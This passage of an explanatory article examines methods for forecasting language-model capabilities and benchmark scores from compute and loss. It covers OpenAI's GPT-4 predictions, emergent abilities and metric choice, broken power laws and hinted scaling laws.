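This gives a rough measure of how much recent progress came from larger training runs. GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4, and its tenfold increase in compute would explain 0.39 of that. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4, but Epoch AI believes it used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would explain at most 0.18. The remaining four-fifths must have come from better methods and data, including reinforcement learning, and from longer reasoning at answer time.

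On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a factor of 50. This uncertainty makes the scale a poor basis for a compute forecast. Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is 1.75 units above GPT-5. Closing that gap with compute alone would take about 33,000 times as much compute, or from about 6,000 to 2 million times as much using the separate figures for each Llama family.

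A single number also doesn't show how models differ across tasks. Anthropic's Claude models do better on coding than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test. The number depends on which benchmarks are included, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves almost doubles its weight, much as the number of arithmetic tests affected the average in the GPT-3 paper.

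The scale also has no human level. Human benchmark scores come from different groups, ranging from crowd workers to hypothetical experts at the 95th percentile, so it is hard to place people on the scale as if they were one more model. Ho and colleagues instead related capability to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The two are closely related (R² = 0.85), and a capability of 4.4 corresponds to tasks of about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, so the forecast assumes that the relationship holds for tasks hundreds of times longer.

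## Whether a single benchmark score can be predicted from loss

Owen's backtest showed that performance on individual tasks is harder to forecast than average performance. But developers often want to predict one ability, such as writing working code, before paying for a training run. OpenAI tried to do this with GPT-4.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor:

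L(C) = a × C^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss was very close to the curve. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest model in the fit used about 2×10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute.

The second prediction was about HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

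−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^−k

This time the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph. They were almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

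An average of logarithms is different from a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. The method also requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. This excludes problems that small models never solve, which are where a sudden new ability would be most likely to appear.

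OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. Models sometimes get worse at an individual HumanEval problem as they grow. Accuracy had also fallen as models grew on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

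OpenAI made these predictions in advance, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known. But outsiders can't check the fit, because OpenAI plotted every model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total. The report also gives no predictions for MMLU or for the professional exams on which it compares GPT-4 with people.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

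In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which smaller models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. Researchers call these emergent abilities. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is an example. Such jumps are hard to forecast because the smaller models' scores show no trend to extend.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 90% per token, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time.

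The same example shows how a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in the score. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

probability of the whole answer = e^(−10 × loss per answer token)

The next table assumes that the loss on the answer tokens halves each time compute increases tenfold.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average probability of a correct token | Probability of the whole answer |
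|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 61% |

On a test of 200 such questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and the next would get three or four. The loss falls at the same rate throughout, but a researcher who looked only at these scores would think the ability appeared somewhere around the third model. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval works similarly. It uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which turns the multiplication back into addition and reveals weak models' slow progress.

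This explains some jumps but not all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* cites studies in which the jump remained after researchers changed the metric. In one of these studies, Du and colleagues found that scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially prone to jumps. A model usually picks the option it assigns the highest probability, so a rise in the probability of the right answer doesn't change the score until that probability exceeds that of every wrong answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

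The strict metric may also be the one that matters in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A smoother metric can help a forecaster predict the jump, but users will still experience a sudden change.

### Forecasting in two steps

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score in two steps, using the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which changes more smoothly than the score. The first step is to fit a curve that predicts this loss, rather than loss on general text, from training compute. The second is to fit another curve, usually a logistic one, that converts the loss to accuracy. Even models that score at chance can help fit the first curve, because their loss on the correct answers may already be falling.

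Meta used this method to forecast multiple-choice scores for its Llama 3 models, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The method is harder to apply to programming because many different programs can solve the same problem, and a model's loss on one reference solution may be a poor predictor of whether it can write another.

Both steps of the method can also introduce error, and the second can magnify an error from the first. Suppose accuracy rises from 27% to 73% as the loss falls by 0.2 nats. If the true accuracy is 50% and the first step overestimates the loss by 0.1 nats, the forecast is 27%, 23 points too low.

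### How often the relation is regular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at New York University re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and performance on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

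That share may make forecasting in general look harder than it is. The researchers counted a task as predictable if its results fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation. Performance that jumps may still follow an S-curve, although an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its lower end. Some irregular results could also come from small models or noisy tests. The figure describes one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that a forecast for another benchmark will fail.

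A more serious problem is that a small change to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, can reverse its conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve against loss. When they instead measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in a conversation, the choice of text changed which group appeared better.

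The researchers also compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues. Three tasks had noticeably different trends in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but improved steadily in the second, which used a version with more answer choices. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

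The BoolQ result gives some reason for optimism, since a wide range of models can reveal a trend that isn't visible in a narrow one. The other results suggest that a forecaster should use the same training data, text for measuring loss and question format for small and large models. Forecasts that combine published scores from many developers, as Finnveden's and Owen's did, can't meet that condition.

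### Accuracy directly from compute

Apple's researchers took a more optimistic view in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics*, published in December 2025. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. Apple fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. The formula is nearly the same as the one OpenAI used for HumanEval pass rates, but Apple applied it to the overall score.

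The formula produces an asymmetrical S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 37%, instead of 50%, and levels off more gradually towards the top. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 1.6 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 10% to 50%, whereas the two steps are equal on a symmetrical logistic curve. If Apple's formula is right, a logistic curve fitted to the lower scores will tend to underestimate the compute needed to reach high scores.

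The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of 3×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest of those runs. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

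In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-step method had an average error of 4.4 points with a straight line as its second step and 4.7 with a logistic curve. The researchers attributed the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so some of the difference may come from the shapes of the curves.

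These results are good, but the extrapolations were short. GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, a ratio nine times that of the longest extrapolation in Apple's test. The formula assumes that accuracy would become perfect with unlimited compute, though the researchers offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers. The choice of ceiling barely changes a forecast of a low score, but it greatly changes the estimate of how much compute the last few points require.

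The method can't detect an ability before it starts to appear. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their scores were too noisy, and they could extrapolate reliably only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. The training data also had to suit the task. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on programming and maths.

### A neural network that forecasts training runs

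In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, researchers at New York University trained a small neural network to predict how a model's accuracy would change during the rest of a training run. They used this network, which learned from the histories of other models' runs, instead of choosing a formula.

The network has 19.5 million parameters. Its training data came from 144 runs, covering 24 text collections and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. With 66 tasks per run, this gave 9,504 curves of accuracy over time. To make a forecast, the network uses a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens of a test text. Two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens, and the individual probabilities preserve that difference.

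The network predicted the rest of each new run from its first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted separately to each task. The researchers gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the model's true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that was given the earlier scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores did not improve the network's predictions. The network estimated its uncertainty fairly well, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

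The test covered only a modest range of compute, because a model's size doesn't change during training and a whole run takes just five times the compute of its first 20%. The researchers also tested the network on larger models than it had trained on, with up to 12 billion parameters, and on one that wasn't a pure transformer. But a developer has to start training a model before the network can forecast its scores, so the network can't estimate how a model a thousand times larger would score.

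The small average error is also less impressive on tasks where scores vary little. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves and 3.9 for always guessing the average score from the training runs. Even that guess was close because most small models score near chance on MMLU. All 66 tasks involve choosing among fixed answers, so the results may not apply to writing text or code.

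In a more practical test, the network predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves. These predictions could help a developer decide which run to continue, a more limited use than forecasting human-level performance.

### Broken power laws and the dispute over sigmoids

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, kept a formula but allowed its slope to change. On log-log axes, their curve is a series of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks:

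y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x ÷ dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

Here y is an error or another measure of performance, and x is compute, model size or amount of data. The symbol Π denotes a product with one factor for each break. The constant a is the limit that y approaches with unlimited scale, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the first slope. For each break, dᵢ is the position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ controls how gradual the bend is.

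With one break and a = 0, y falls as x^(−c₀) when x is well below d₁, because the factor in brackets is close to 1. When x is well above d₁, the factor is close to (x ÷ d₁)^(−c₁), so y falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The curve therefore gets steeper after the break if c₁ is positive and flatter if it is negative.

With enough breaks, this formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit proves very little. Caballero and colleagues tested it on larger scales than those in the fit. On a collection of language tasks, it gave the most accurate extrapolation 75% of the time, compared with 10% for the next-best formula. On image classification, the figures were 69% and 14%. Some of their language forecasts reached more than ten times the largest scale in the fit, and one set reached more than 100,000 times that scale.

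In a discussion below *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023), Caballero urged Finnveden to replace his S-curves with this kind of formula, arguing that S-curves don't extrapolate accurately.

The two formulas are more closely related than the dispute suggests. Finnveden's sigmoid can be written in terms of the remaining error:

1 − score = (1 + (C ÷ C₀)^k)^(−1)

This is a broken power law with one break at C₀, a first slope of zero and a final slope of k. Finnveden assumed symmetry by using the same k for the early rise from chance, but a broken power law can use a different constant there.

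The two curves can give very different compute estimates near the top of the scale. If k is 1, going from 90% to 99% takes 11 times the compute on a sigmoid, but about 2,000 times on a broken power law with the same early rise and a final slope of 0.3.

Finnveden thought it plausible that the speed at which models rise above chance doesn't show how fast they will approach the maximum. A simple version of Caballero's method would plot the remaining error on log-log axes, find the last group of points that form a line, and extend that line. But Finnveden thought his data were too noisy for this, so he suggested a line through all scores above about 50% instead. He also noted that such a line would miss a slope that was still changing gradually.

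Caballero's criticism of the sigmoid is sound, but his alternative needs more data than Finnveden had. His formula with one break has six constants, while Finnveden's sigmoid had two once he had fixed the maximum. Fitting six constants to results from eight GPT-3 models and PaLM would leave little information to check the fit.

Later comparisons don't clearly favour broken power laws either. In Apple's test, a broken power law had an average error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler formula, though each was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, logistic curves and broken power laws had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models.

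### Why a later break stays hidden

Neither formula can predict a break that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this by training transformers on four-digit addition. Performance began to improve much faster at a training set of about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the later results accurately only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Each point in their graph was the average of more than 1,000 training runs, far more than any developer could afford for a large language model.

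They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging an unlimited number of runs. The fit still needed points up to about 415, where the break occurs. Removing the noise meant they no longer needed data from well beyond the break, but they still couldn't predict it using only data from well before it.

The formula shows why. If c₁ is 1 and the bend is gradual (f₁ = 1), performance is already 9% away from the first straight line at a tenth of the distance to the break. If the bend is sharp (f₁ = 0.1), the difference is only 0.01% even at half the distance, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide.

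A forecaster can always add another break to the formula, but the data won't show where to put it. A sigmoid assumes that there is only one break. This makes its forecasts look more certain than those of a more flexible formula, but it provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

### Giving small models partial hints

This limit applies to scores plotted against scale alone. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) adds a second variable, the amount of help a model receives. It reports that accuracy rises smoothly with more help, even for a model that scores close to zero without any.

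The researchers tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. The third combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. They can increase each kind of hint gradually from nothing.

They then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

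accuracy = max(F, B + (T − B) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

H is the hint level, and σ is a logistic curve from 0 to 1. B and T are the bottom and top of the fitted curve, and F is a minimum score that accounts for lucky guesses. In the formula, hints substitute for scale, so raising H by one unit has the same effect as increasing compute by β₂ ÷ β₁ orders of magnitude. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

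The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On the maths problems in GSM8K, their unaided scores stayed close to zero until about 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9×10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used the teacher method to predict the score of the 10²³ FLOP model from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Unaided accuracy didn't start to rise until well above 10²⁰ FLOP.

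The result depended on having several versions of each small model, trained from different random starting points. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged the available versions of each model and 10.2 points when they used only the original version. The two simpler kinds of hint were less accurate on their own when extrapolating by more than a factor of ten. One predicted too much progress and the other too little, so the researchers averaged their predictions.

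They also tested these averaged forecasts on families of post-trained models. An ordinary curve fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score close to 100% on a set of competition maths problems. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

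Delphi was the only one of the five families trained as a series for studying scale. The researchers also chose their formula after examining results from the full range of models, including the largest. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were a stricter test in this respect, because OpenAI made them before the final results were known.

Hints also require worked solutions that someone has checked. The teacher method needs a stronger model as well, and for Delphi that model had to use the same tokenizer. These requirements are easy to meet for school maths. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to find as models improve, and their method has no solution to reveal for unsolved research problems.
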